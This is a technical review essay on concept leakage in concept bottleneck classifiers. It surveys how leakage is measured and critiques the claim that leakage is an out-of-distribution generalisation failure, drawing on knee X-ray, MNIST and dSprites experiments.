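# Out-of-distribution generalisation as a cause of concept leakage in partially supervised classifiers

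## Classifiers that predict through named concepts

A concept-based classifier assigns a label in two steps. It first scores the input on a list of concepts that people have named in advance, such as "striped" or "has a tail", and then computes the label from those scores alone. Researchers build these classifiers so that a person can read the scores as the reasons for the label and correct any score that is wrong. Concept leakage is a defect in which the scores carry information beyond the concepts themselves. This matters because the label then depends partly on that extra information, while developers tell users that it depends on the named concepts.

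Leakage has several competing explanations. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, argued that it is a failure of out-of-distribution generalisation, meaning roughly that it appears when a model receives inputs unlike its training data. They proposed preventing it with a model that rejects such inputs.

### The concept bottleneck model

The standard concept-based classifier is the concept bottleneck model (CBM). Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named it in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, but computer-vision researchers had built similar systems for faces and animals by 2009. Ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate than those early systems.

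One of Koh and colleagues' two test cases was knee osteoarthritis. Radiologists grade its severity on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale by looking for findings in the X-ray such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space. The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running study of patients with the disease or at high risk of it. They cover 36,369 observations (one knee at one visit) from 4,172 people and include radiologists' readings of both the findings and the overall grade. Koh and colleagues used ten of the findings as concepts and merged the two lowest grades, so the label runs from 0 to 3.

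Write x for the X-ray, c for the ten true findings and y for the grade. The concept encoder g maps the X-ray to ten scores, and the label predictor f maps those scores to a grade:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The hat marks a prediction. The label predictor receives only ten numbers, not the X-ray, and this restriction is the "bottleneck". In the knee model, g is a large image-recognition network and f is a small three-layer network. Many other CBMs use a single linear layer for f, which gives each concept a weight that a person can inspect.

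The design assumes that once the concepts are known, the input holds no further information about the label. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on CBMs, states this as a conditional independence. If the concept list is too short for the assumption to hold, the model either loses accuracy or passes the missing information through the scores. For knees the list is fairly good. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021), a label predictor given the true values of all ten findings had a root-mean-square error of 0.16 grades. CBMs working from the X-ray had errors of 0.42 to 0.44, so most of the difficulty seems to lie in reading the image.

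### Two losses and three ways of training

A CBM learns from examples that carry both concept labels and a final label. Training therefore has two errors to reduce. The concept loss measures how far the scores are from the true concepts, and the label loss measures how far the predicted label is from the true one. For the knee model both are squared differences. With i running over the training examples and j over the concepts, Koh and colleagues' three training modes are:

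- Independent: g minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ (gⱼ(xᵢ) − cᵢⱼ)², and f separately minimises Σᵢ (f(cᵢ) − yᵢ)².
- Sequential: g minimises the same concept loss and then stays fixed, while f minimises Σᵢ (f(g(xᵢ)) − yᵢ)².
- Joint: g and f together minimise Σᵢ (f(g(xᵢ)) − yᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ (gⱼ(xᵢ) − cᵢⱼ)², for some λ > 0.

(For yes/no concepts and for classes, a loss suited to probabilities replaces the squared difference.)

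In independent training, f learns from the true findings, but in use it receives predicted ones, which are noisier. Sequential training removes this mismatch by training f on the predictions. The label loss reaches the concept encoder g only in joint training, where g can predict the concepts less accurately if that improves the label predictions. The parameter λ controls this trade-off. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. When λ is zero, the concept labels have no influence and the model is an ordinary network with a narrow layer in the middle.

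On the knee task, the bottleneck did not increase error. Joint and sequential models both had an error of 0.418, independent models 0.435, and an ordinary network 0.441. The bottleneck did reduce accuracy on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs covering 200 bird species, where Koh and colleagues used 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour as concepts. The ordinary network got the species wrong 17.5% of the time, the independent and sequential CBMs about 24%, and the joint CBM 19.9%. The joint model recovered most of the lost accuracy with the same 112 attributes, although it predicted those attributes only slightly better than the other CBMs did. Koh and colleagues attributed its advantage to its freedom to modify the concepts, which raises some doubt about what the modified scores mean.

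### Soft and hard concepts

A concept score can reach the label predictor in soft or hard form. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, call a representation soft when it is a real number expressing the model's confidence that the concept is present. A hard concept is the same score rounded to yes or no. If two birds score 0.97 and 0.62 on "striped chest", both round to yes, but a label predictor that receives the soft scores can use the difference between them.

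Most published CBMs use soft concepts, according to Knab and colleagues. A soft concept's value is a real number but need not be a probability. In Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models, f receives the logit, an unbounded number that the sigmoid function would convert to a probability between 0 and 1. The logit and the probability carry the same information because each determines the other.

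Whether rounding concept values lowers accuracy depends heavily on the concept list. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared three CBMs with hard concepts and three with soft ones. On the bird photographs, the hard models reached 72–73% accuracy and the soft models 70–74%. On PartImageNet, an image collection with only 40 concepts (object parts) for 158 classes, the hard models reached 9–10% and the soft models 71–75%. A classifier given the true yes/no values of all 40 concepts reached only about 12%, so most of the soft models' accuracy must come from information in the decimals of their concept values rather than from knowing which parts are present.

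Such a surplus can be measured using mutual information, a quantity from information theory. The mutual information between two variables is the amount, in bits, by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. For example, a written record of a fair coin toss shares one bit with that toss and none with a separate toss. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) uses mutual information to detect leakage by checking whether the learned concepts share more information with the label than the true concepts do.

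### Concept interventions

Because the label depends only on the scores, a user can overwrite a score and have the label recomputed without retraining the model. This is called a concept intervention. For example, if the knee model gives a high score for a bone spur and the radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an image artefact, she can set the score to its correct value, and f computes a new grade from the corrected list. The intervention changes only a number inside the model, so the concept need not be a cause of the patient's condition. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which does not cause arthritis but is correlated with it, so correcting a wrong swelling score can still improve the grade.

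They simulated interventions by replacing predicted concept values with the true values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten findings cut the error on knees from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent models did best once all ten were corrected, as expected, since their label predictors had been trained on true values. However, correcting the concepts of a joint model with a very low λ of 0.01 made its grades slightly worse. Its scores no longer corresponded well to the findings they were named after, so the true value of a finding was the wrong input for f.

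Logits are unbounded, so no logit value obviously means "yes". For the bird models, Koh and colleagues replaced the logit with the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept was present, and with the 5th percentile if it was absent.

Those experiments assumed that the person correcting the concepts never makes mistakes. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which 705 people used CBMs. In a task to tell two sparrow species apart, participants who could edit the concepts classified 88% of birds correctly on trials where they made an edit and 79% where they made none. In a task to spot fraudulent emails, which used vaguer concepts such as "time pressure", accuracy was about the same with edits (82%) as without (83%). About a third of the participants who could edit never did. The sparrow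 result is encouraging, but participants chose when to edit, so some of the gap may reflect who was paying attention.

According to Margeloiu and colleagues, a CBM should let the user see which concepts matter for the label, predict the label from the concepts alone, and predict it better when true concepts replace predicted ones. The first and third properties are of little use unless each score measures the concept it is named after.

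### Generative factors and partial supervision

An X-ray reflects much more than ten findings, including the patient's build, the angle of the knee and the exposure. Such properties of the world, which together determine the input, are called generative factors. Marconato and colleagues assume that only some of these factors are interpretable to the user, and that a good concept score should track one of the interpretable ones.

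Generative factors are easiest to see in artificial data. Marconato and colleagues use dSprites, a collection of small black-and-white pictures that each show a single shape. Five factors completely determine each picture: shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. The collection has one picture for every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 × 32 positions, or 737,280 pictures in total.

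Concept labels seldom cover everything. "Partial supervision" can mean that some factors have no labels on any example, or that some examples have labels for few or no factors. The knee data have both gaps. Radiologists recorded 18 findings, but Koh and colleagues dropped eight of them, including cysts and calcium deposits in the cartilage, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays. Cysts therefore appear in some of the X-rays without a concept to represent them. Some examples already lacked labels because the Osteoarthritis Initiative had most findings read only for participants who had reached grade 2 on the original scale in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier practice and entered zeros, assuming that unread findings were absent.

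Annotating more examples with the same concepts fixes a shortage of labelled examples, but it adds no labels for factors that those concepts leave out. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) places all concept-based models on one scale from full supervision to none, which is a handy overview but blurs the difference between these two gaps. Marconato and colleagues deal with both. They vary the share of labelled examples from 1% to 100% to test how well concept scores match the factors. Their account of leakage, however, is based on unlabelled factors. In their leakage experiments, every training example has its concept labels, but a whole factor, such as the position of the shape, has no label.

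### Unfamiliar inputs

The training distribution describes which inputs appear during training and how often. A distribution shift is any difference between it and the distribution of inputs the model receives later. A shift is mild if, for example, a hospital sends in a larger share of severe cases than the training set had, but the training set included knees of every grade.

Other shifts produce inputs outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs, or of factor combinations, that the distribution can produce. Such inputs are called out-of-distribution (OOD). For example, if no training patient had a metal implant, an X-ray showing one is OOD. A new combination of familiar values can also be OOD. If every square in the training pictures is near the centre, a square in the corner is OOD, even if the training set has many ellipses in corners.

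OOD generalisation means answering correctly on unfamiliar inputs, whereas OOD detection only requires a model to flag them as unfamiliar. For example, a doctor who refers a patient to a specialist because the scan is unlike any they have seen has detected an unfamiliar case without diagnosing it.

Current CBMs generalise poorly to new combinations of attributes. Alshami and colleagues tested six bird models on SUB, a set of synthetic images in which one of a bird's attributes is replaced by another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28–34% of cases, which is below chance. On ordinary photographs, five of the six had scored 95–96% on concept accuracy. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the drop, because roughly nine in ten attributes are absent from any given bird, so a model can score highly by mostly predicting that attributes are absent. Still, the results fit Alshami and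 colleagues' preferred explanation, that the models memorise a fixed list of attributes for each species instead of detecting each attribute separately.

Marconato and colleagues describe leakage as a problem of generalisation, but their model, GlanceNet, addresses it by detecting and rejecting inputs that do not resemble the training data. According to *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), training with some concept labels prevents leakage on familiar inputs, and refusing to predict prevents it on unfamiliar ones.

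## What concept leakage is and how it is measured

Margeloiu and colleagues found an early sign of leakage when they trained knee CBMs whose bottleneck contained only one of the ten X-ray findings, repeating this for each finding. For comparison, they gave a label predictor the true value of the same finding. One finding alone predicts the grade poorly, so they expected errors to rise sharply.

| What the label predictor received | Error in grades, across the ten findings | Findings on which it beat the true value |
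|---|---|---|
| Score from joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 10 of 10 |
| Score from sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 9 of 10 |
| Score from independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 6 of 10 |
| True value of the finding | 0.59–0.80 | – |

The jointly trained models hardly got worse. With only the tenth finding, the joint model's error was 0.44, compared with 0.42 with all ten. Using the true value of that finding instead gave an error of 0.80.

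To see why this reveals leakage, suppose that half of all knees without a bone spur have grade 0 and half have grade 2. For someone who knows only that the spur is absent, the guess with the smallest squared error is 1, which is always one grade off. A noisy reading of the spur cannot improve on that. A model that gets closer must have information about the grade that the true finding lacks, and in these models it can reach the label predictor only through the one score. In symbols, if the score ĉ held nothing about the grade y beyond the true finding c, then every function h would satisfy

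E[(y − h(ĉ))²] ≥ E[Var(y | c)]

where the right-hand side is the error of the best possible predictor from c. The joint models broke this limit. A finding takes only a few values, so a real-valued score has room for an estimate of the grade as well, and joint training rewards a score that includes one.

The smaller margins in the table are harder to interpret, because even independent training, where the encoder never receives the grade, did better than the true value on six findings, by up to 0.05. A plausible reason is that when the encoder cannot distinguish between two values, it outputs a score between them, and these intermediate scores track how damaged the knee looks overall. The scores then carry extra information that the encoder was not trained to supply. The joint models' margins of 0.11 to 0.36 are much too large to be explained this way.

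Another limitation is that the comparison can show leakage but cannot rule it out. A model can leak and still perform worse than the true concepts, as happened with all ten findings, if its errors in identifying concepts from the X-ray outweigh any benefit from leakage.

### Defining the extra information

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information about the label that the scores add once the true concepts are known:

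I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the bone-spur example, knowing that the spur is absent leaves one bit of uncertainty about the grade, which is equally likely to be 0 or 2. If the spur score is 0.1 for every grade-0 knee and 0.3 for every grade-2 knee, knowing the score leaves no uncertainty, so the score leaks one bit. The concept prediction is still correct for every knee, because both scores round to "absent".

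To estimate the quantity, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then compare how well each predicts the label. They tested this on artificial data with a controlled amount of leakage, and the estimates mostly fell as the real amount fell. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for real information. They attribute these to noise and the limits of the estimator, which could also produce small positive estimates when there is no leakage.

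*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage more broadly, as any information from outside the concept set, whether or not it concerns the label. A knee score that reveals which X-ray machine took the picture would then leak even if the machine is unrelated to the grade. The difference matters when someone later uses the same scores to predict a different label.

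### Surplus accuracy

The knee comparison becomes a general measure if one subtracts the accuracy of the best predictor from true concepts. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this surplus as

Λ = max(ACC_model − ACC_optimal, 0)

They applied it to FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten equally common classes. Their shorter concept list sorts the ten classes into six groups. "Tops", for example, covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. The best predictor from true concepts can get one class right in each group, which gives 60% accuracy. A standard CBM with soft concepts reached 91.2%, so Λ is about 31 points. When they replaced the model's concept scores with true concept values, accuracy fell to roughly the 60% limit, as expected if the rest came from leakage.

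The 60% limit is exact, but researchers usually don't know the optimal accuracy, so they train a classifier to estimate it. Kalampalikis and colleagues use a linear classifier, which can be too weak. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four right, or 75%, while a small nonlinear network gets all four right from the same true values. A CBM with a nonlinear label predictor would then show a surplus of 25 points without any leakage.

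The measure also cannot detect leakage when the true concepts already give 100% accuracy, as they did on two of the four datasets in that work. No model can exceed that accuracy, so Λ is zero on those datasets whatever information the scores contain.

### Probes

A probe is a separate model used to predict, from the concept scores alone, information those scores should not contain. The digit-parity and moved-shape tests that support the out-of-distribution argument work this way.

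One standard version checks whether the score for one concept gives away the others. For k concepts, a researcher trains a small network for each pair to predict the true value of concept j from the learned score of concept i. The network's success goes into a table π, as a number that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A second table holds the same numbers for the true concepts, which may be correlated anyway. The oracle impurity score (OIS) measures the distance between the tables:

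OIS = (2/k) × ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖

The double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. If two concepts are unrelated, predicting each from the other's true values would give 0.5. If using the learned scores instead raises both results to 0.8 and nothing else changes, the OIS is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* reports two faults in this score. The score was well above zero for hard CBMs, often as high as for models that leaked heavily. It also changed considerably when the researchers recomputed it for the same model, because each computation trains new networks.

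A successful probe also does not show whether the label predictor uses the information. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using generated pictures of fictional robots. Each robot's body parts are known, and a known rule assigns it to one of two types. In one experiment, the concept list had an entry for each of the six foot styles in the training data, but the test robots had ten styles. All six concepts are false for a robot with an unfamiliar foot, so even their correct values cannot show whether the foot is pointed or flat.

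The researchers probed a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number. On robots with unfamiliar feet, the probe recovered the foot shape at least 99% of the time in each of four training runs, so the information was there. Yet in one run, changing the feet from flat to pointed moved the label predictor's output by 8.4 units for familiar styles and by only 0.1 for unfamiliar ones. The probe's accuracy also depended on its training data. Probes trained on familiar feet correctly identified the shape of unfamiliar ones between 30% and 90% of the time.

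### The concepts-task and interconcept scores

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* proposes two scores that need no probe. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is the extra information that a learned concept has about the label, as a share of the label's total uncertainty:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) is the extra information that two learned concepts have about each other:

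ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Averaging over concepts, or over pairs of concepts, gives one figure of each kind for the whole model.

Suppose two unrelated concepts are each present half the time, and the label is "yes" if at least one is present. The label has 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the true value of concept 1 removes 0.31 bits. Suppose also that the score for concept 1 is 0.9 when that concept is present, 0.4 when only concept 2 is present and 0.1 when neither is. Rounding this score always gives the correct value of concept 1, but the unrounded score determines the label completely. Its CTL is (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81, or about 0.62. If the score for concept 2 is its true value, the two scores share half a bit of information, while the true concepts share none, and the ICL is about 0.41.

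Accuracy would not reveal this, and the same happens in trained models. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* describes two soft CBMs for 3dshapes, a set of artificial images of simple solids. Both predicted the concepts and the labels with 100% accuracy. When the researchers replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, one model still matched the accuracy of a label predictor trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. The two leakage scores correctly distinguished these models. Across eight sets of models, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and the OIS did worse than CTL on every set.

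Alshami and colleagues have since adopted CTL as their measure of leakage, and they separately test whether each true concept matches one predicted concept much better than any other. But scores from different papers are not always comparable. For example, *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) divides both terms of the ICL by the entropies of the learned concepts. Suppose two true concepts have one bit of entropy each and share 0.5 bits, while the two learned concepts have two bits each and share 0.8 bits. The original formula gives 0.8/2 − 0.5/1, which is negative and counts as zero. The altered formula gives (0.8 − 0.5)/2 = 0.15.

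CTL and ICL can both miss leakage because of how they are calculated. CTL subtracts totals, so a concept score that loses 0.3 bits through poor concept prediction and gains 0.3 bits through leakage has a CTL of zero. CTL also considers concepts one at a time. If the decimals of two concept scores look random separately but reveal the label in combination, both CTL and ICL are zero, while the conditional measure of Makonnen and colleagues would detect the leak.

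The robot benchmark shows a further problem. Skirzyński and colleagues computed both scores on it for four kinds of model, training each kind once.

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

Until a user corrects a concept, the energy-based CBM predicts the label from an encoding of the image and not from its concepts. It can therefore predict the label without extra information in its concept scores, which is why it shows almost no leakage in this table. Choosing a model by this table would mean choosing the energy-based CBM, even though its concepts explain its decisions least.

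The standard CBM's row can mislead in the opposite direction. Skirzyński and colleagues also intervened by giving each model its own answers, rounded to yes or no. This changes no concept, so any drop in accuracy comes from losing the finer values. The standard CBM's accuracy with these concepts did not change, which suggests that it did not use the extra information behind its CTL of 0.05 to predict labels. Accuracy did fall for a label-free CBM, which takes its concept labels from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. With concepts written by a language model, the rounded answers lowered its accuracy by 7.8 points on the robots concerned, exactly as much as the true values did. Of these checks, this one comes closest to measuring whether a model relies on leakage, and it needs no retraining.

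### Shuffled concept labels

Another approach is to make the concept labels uninformative and test whether the model still classifies accurately. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, randomly reassigns the concept labels among the training images, so that each image keeps its class but receives another image's concept labels, and then retrains the model. Suppose the data are 50 zebras and 50 horses, and the concept is "striped". After shuffling, about half of the "striped" labels belong to horses. A model that relies on the concept should be right about half the time, so one that reaches 95% accuracy must be using other information.

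Park ran the test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where guessing gives 1% accuracy. A hard CBM and Park's own model, which also uses hard concepts, both scored 1.0%. A stochastic CBM, which models correlations between concepts, scored 5.0%. A label-free CBM scored 65.3%, almost as high as it scored with the correct concept labels. Giving the models the true concept values then sharply lowered the label-free CBM's accuracy and raised that of the other three.

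This fits a result in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) about concept layers added to already trained networks. On the same photographs, layers built from random directions were about as accurate as layers of equal size built from named concepts. A bottleneck with enough continuous values can pass on most of the information needed to predict the label, whatever the values are called.

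The shuffled test measures how well a design can perform when its concepts carry no useful information. The original model may have leaked a different amount, because a model trained jointly on useful concept labels may have less to gain from other information.

### Leakage and similar faults

An incomplete concept set is a fault in the annotations that exists before anyone trains a model. The robots with unfamiliar feet show fairly clearly how it differs from leakage. After correcting every listed concept, Skirzyński and colleagues found that the standard CBM classified 77% of those robots correctly and 92% of the others. True concept values cannot leak, so the gap comes from the missing foot concept alone. The CEM had the same incomplete list, but it leaked because its embeddings revealed the foot shape.

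Wrong concept predictions are also different from leakage. The robot models detected knees no better than chance, so the knee score was wrong half the time. Correcting it improved the labels, whereas correcting a leaky score tends to make them worse. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) describe a harder case in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*. They masked parts of a photograph of a green violetear, a hummingbird. Several scores for the hidden parts rose, and two of the four concepts shown in the paper became wrong, but the CBM still named the right species. They consider this consistent with leakage, and it may be, but the model's many other concepts might have been enough to identify the bird.

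A side channel is a path that carries information from the image to the label predictor without passing through the concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues add one openly, and their model reaches 92.4% on the clothing pictures, where the concepts alone allow only 60%. They exempt such models from the surplus measure because the extra accuracy has a declared source. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) instead counts side channels and bypasses as forms of leakage. The energy-based CBM is hard to classify because its direct path from image to label is part of the published design, but a user who sees only the concept list cannot tell that the path exists. If leakage means extra information in the concept scores, this model barely leaks, yet its concept list is just as misleading to the user.

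Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that merely accompanies the right one in the training data, as when a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. Makonnen and colleagues call leakage an instance of it. The two overlap, but a model can take a shortcut without leaking. In the bird data that Koh and colleagues prepared, all training birds of a species have the same concept labels, so an encoder could memorise each species' list, as Alshami and colleagues suspect, without looking at, say, the wing. If the encoder outputs exact yes/no values and all are correct, they contain no information beyond the true concepts, so nothing leaks. Margeloiu and colleagues found hints of such memorisation in maps of the pixels that influenced the "wing pattern" score, which covered the whole bird even in a model with independent training. However, they suspected that the mapping methods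 might be unsuited to CBMs.

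## The argument that leakage is a failure to generalise out of distribution

Mahinpei and colleagues traced leakage to soft scores, and Margeloiu and colleagues traced it to joint training. Marconato and colleagues looked for the cause in the data instead. In their account, an encoder learns from inputs in which some properties of the world never change, and its scores become inaccurate when those properties vary.

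The argument rests on a simple model of how data are generated. Generative factors G, such as an object's shape and position, determine the input X, and the concept encoder turns X into scores Z. Background causes C, which include the label, influence the factors, so two factors can be correlated even though changing one does not change the other. A switch variable T, which is 1 for training data and 0 for data the classifier receives later, also influences the factors.

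C, T → G → X → Z

### The argument step by step

Marconato and colleagues divide the factors into a group G_V that varies during training and a group G_F that does not. The argument then has five premises:

1. During training, the factors in G_F stay at or very near one set of values g′. In symbols, p(G_F | T = 1) = δ(g′), where δ puts all the probability on a single point.
2. G_V and G_F are statistically dependent.
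3. An encoder trained with labels for G_V learns scores that approximate G_V. Because of the dependence, those scores also carry information about G_F.
4. Later inputs come from a different distribution, p(X, G | T = 0), in which G_F varies.
5. A CBM cannot tell which of the two distributions an input came from, so it treats unfamiliar inputs like familiar ones.

They conclude that leakage is a special form of distribution shift, and that a model can prevent it by estimating T for each input and rejecting those for which T appears to be 0. More surprisingly, they also conclude from the dependence that additional concept labels should make leakage worse, because the scores reveal more about G_F the better they match G_V.

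### Reading parity from "is 4" and "is 5"

The first test uses MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The concepts are "is 4" and "is 5", and the label is whether the digit is odd or even. The images to be labelled include no 4s or 5s, so both concepts are false for every image. Someone who knew only the true concept values would have to guess the label, and would be right half the time.

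Mahinpei and colleagues devised this test to show that leakage does not require joint training. They trained an encoder first, froze it, and then trained a small neural network to predict parity from the encoder's two scores. The network reached 69% accuracy.

In the 2022 replication, Marconato and colleagues trained the encoder only on 4s and 5s, with concept labels for every image. They then froze it, scored images of the other eight digits, and fitted a logistic regression (a linear classifier) to predict parity from the scores. They evaluated this classifier on new images of the same eight digits and converted its accuracy to a leakage figure:

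leakage = 2 × |accuracy − ½|

Leakage is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect prediction. The CBM's leakage was about 28%, which corresponds to 64% accuracy. A GlanceNet with its rejection step removed had leakage of about 30%. This variant is an autoencoder, so it also learns to reconstruct the image from its internal variables.

| | Mahinpei and colleagues | Marconato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
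| Digits the concept encoder learned from | No 4s or 5s, if the description is literal | Only 4s and 5s |
| Digits used to train and test the parity classifier | No 4s or 5s | No 4s or 5s |
| Parity classifier | Neural network with two hidden layers | Logistic regression |
| CBM's parity accuracy | 69% | About 64% |
| CBM's leakage by the formula above | 38% | About 28% |

The first row matters most for the argument. Mahinpei and colleagues write that there were "zero instances of fours or fives in both training and hold-out data". Taken literally, this means that their encoder was trained and tested on the same eight digits, and that the correct label for both concepts was always "no". The 69% would then be a case of leakage without distribution shift.

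However, their explanation of the result fits an encoder that had seen some 4s. They argue that a soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so the scores preserve much of the variation between images. The "is 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the first principal component, the single direction along which the images differ most. That component alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy. An encoder could hardly learn the boundary without seeing any 4s, so perhaps the quoted sentence describes only the parity data. If so, the encoder might have learned from all ten digits, in which case the eight test digits would be familiar. The 69% is therefore weak evidence that unfamiliar inputs cause leakage.

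The 28% does involve a distribution shift. In the replication, every training image was either a 4 or a 5, so the concept labels were always (1, 0) or (0, 1). The correct answer for all the later images is (0, 0), which never occurred in training. The encoder could minimise its loss by learning a single quantity, whether an image looks more like a 4 or a 5. Consistent with this, a plot of the GlanceNet's scores shows the training images lying along one diagonal. If 7s and 9s tend to look more like 4s, and 0s and 8s more like 5s, this quantity separates some odd digits from some even ones.

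### Moving shapes away from the centre

For their other test, Marconato and colleagues used the dSprites pictures. They trained the encoder on pictures that were all labelled with shape, size and rotation, but not position, and the shape was always at or very near the centre. The encoder had five outputs, one for each of the three shapes and one each for size and rotation.

After freezing the encoder, they gave it pictures with the shape in other places and fitted a logistic regression to predict a label that depended only on position. They fitted the classifier on 80% of these pictures and tested it on the other 20%. Shape, size and rotation are unrelated to position, so correct concept scores would not help predict the label. The CBM's leakage was 80%, and the autoencoder variant's was 98%. If the two classes were equally common, these figures correspond to accuracies of 90% and 99%.

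The paper's main text labels a shape positive if it lies within a fixed distance of the corner (0, 0), but in the appendix the task is to tell the bottom-left corner from the top-right one. The leakage formula assumes that guessing gives 50% accuracy, which is reasonable for two equal corners but may not be for the distance-based label. If only a tenth of the shapes were within the fixed distance, a classifier that always answered "negative" would have 90% accuracy and an apparent leakage of 80%. Plots of the scores show positive and negative examples well separated, so the leakage is almost certainly real, but its size is less certain.

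### Whether the factors must be dependent

The premise that G_V and G_F are dependent cannot be about the training data. A factor that never changes is independent of everything else. The premise makes sense only if one pools the two distributions:

p(G) = p(T = 1) p(G | T = 1) + p(T = 0) p(G | T = 0)

The digit concepts are dependent in the pooled data, because an image of a 4 is not also an image of a 7. If all ten digits are equally common, the true values of "is 4" and "is 5" remove 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the other eight digits. But those values only reveal whether the image is one of the eight, which is the same information as T. Among the eight, both concepts are always false, and four digits are odd and four even, so the dependence cannot explain how a classifier predicts parity.

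The digit test also fits the generative model poorly. Turning a 4 into a 7 changes two of the supposed factors at once, but the model requires each factor to be able to change without affecting the others. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge this and report that GlanceNets work on the digits anyway.

The moved shapes are a clearer counterexample. dSprites has one picture for every combination of factors, so a square is no more likely than an ellipse to be in a corner. Shape and position are independent in the training data and in the later data, and they remain so when the two are pooled, provided that each shape is equally common in both. The premise is false here, yet the leakage figures are about three times those for digits. The tasks are too different for the ratio to mean much, but the result shows that leakage can occur when the factors are independent.

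### Whether better concept learning leaks more

The digit example is also evidence against the claim that leakage grows as the scores approach the true concepts. A perfect encoder would output (0, 0) for every image of the eight other digits. The parity classifier would then receive the same input for all of those images, so it could do no better than chance, and leakage would be zero.

The claim is more plausible if "better" means better on 4s and 5s alone. Labels for those digits don't directly constrain the scores for a 7, so adding more of them may well not stop the leakage. That is a reason to doubt that more labels help, but not to expect them to make leakage worse. Marconato and colleagues gave every encoder full concept labels in both leakage tests, so neither test measures how leakage changes with the amount of labelling.

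The definition of leakage also poses a problem for the claim. If two factors are correlated, the true value of one carries information about the other, and a perfect score carries the same information. This shared information is not leakage, because the true concepts already contain it. A correlation in the training data can still cause leakage if the encoder learns to detect one factor from another, but the score then measures its concept less accurately on inputs where the two factors don't follow that correlation.

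### A version without dependence

The other premises support a simpler argument. For scores trained with squared error, the concept loss is an average over training inputs only:

E[ Σⱼ (gⱼ(x) − cⱼ)² | T = 1 ]

Two encoders that agree on every training input have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. Training therefore gives no reason to prefer an encoder that ignores position over one that uses it.

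For example, suppose an encoder has one score for each of the three shapes, and the true values are 1 for the shape in the picture and 0 for the other two. Let p be the horizontal position, from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and suppose that p is exactly 0.5 throughout training. Compare two encoders:

- Encoder A outputs the true value cⱼ for each shape.
- Encoder B outputs cⱼ + 0.2(p − 0.5).

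On the training pictures the added term is zero, so both encoders have a loss of zero. At the left edge, encoder B subtracts 0.1 from each score, so the three scores add up to 0.7, while at the right edge they add up to 1.3. A linear classifier can therefore distinguish left from right perfectly using encoder B's scores, although those scores are supposed to describe only shape.

Encoder B also shows that leakage does not require poor concept accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. When its scores are rounded to 0 or 1, it identifies every shape correctly in every position, so it generalises perfectly by the usual standard of concept accuracy. It fails to generalise in the sense that it lacks invariance, because its scores change when only the position changes. Poor concept accuracy is not sufficient for leakage either. An encoder that gave identical scores to all off-centre shapes would be useless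 for recognising them, but its scores could not reveal which corner a shape was in.

Marconato and colleagues measured how well a classifier could predict position from the scores, but did not report how accurate the scores were for the moved shapes. Their encoders could have resembled encoder B or been badly wrong about shape as well.

The simpler argument also weakens the case that rejecting unfamiliar inputs is the only remedy for leakage. A standard CBM cannot recognise unfamiliar inputs, but an encoder built so that position cannot affect its scores would not need to recognise unfamiliar positions. However, the designer would have to know in advance which fixed factors might later vary.

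### The encoder fails, while the classifier is on familiar ground

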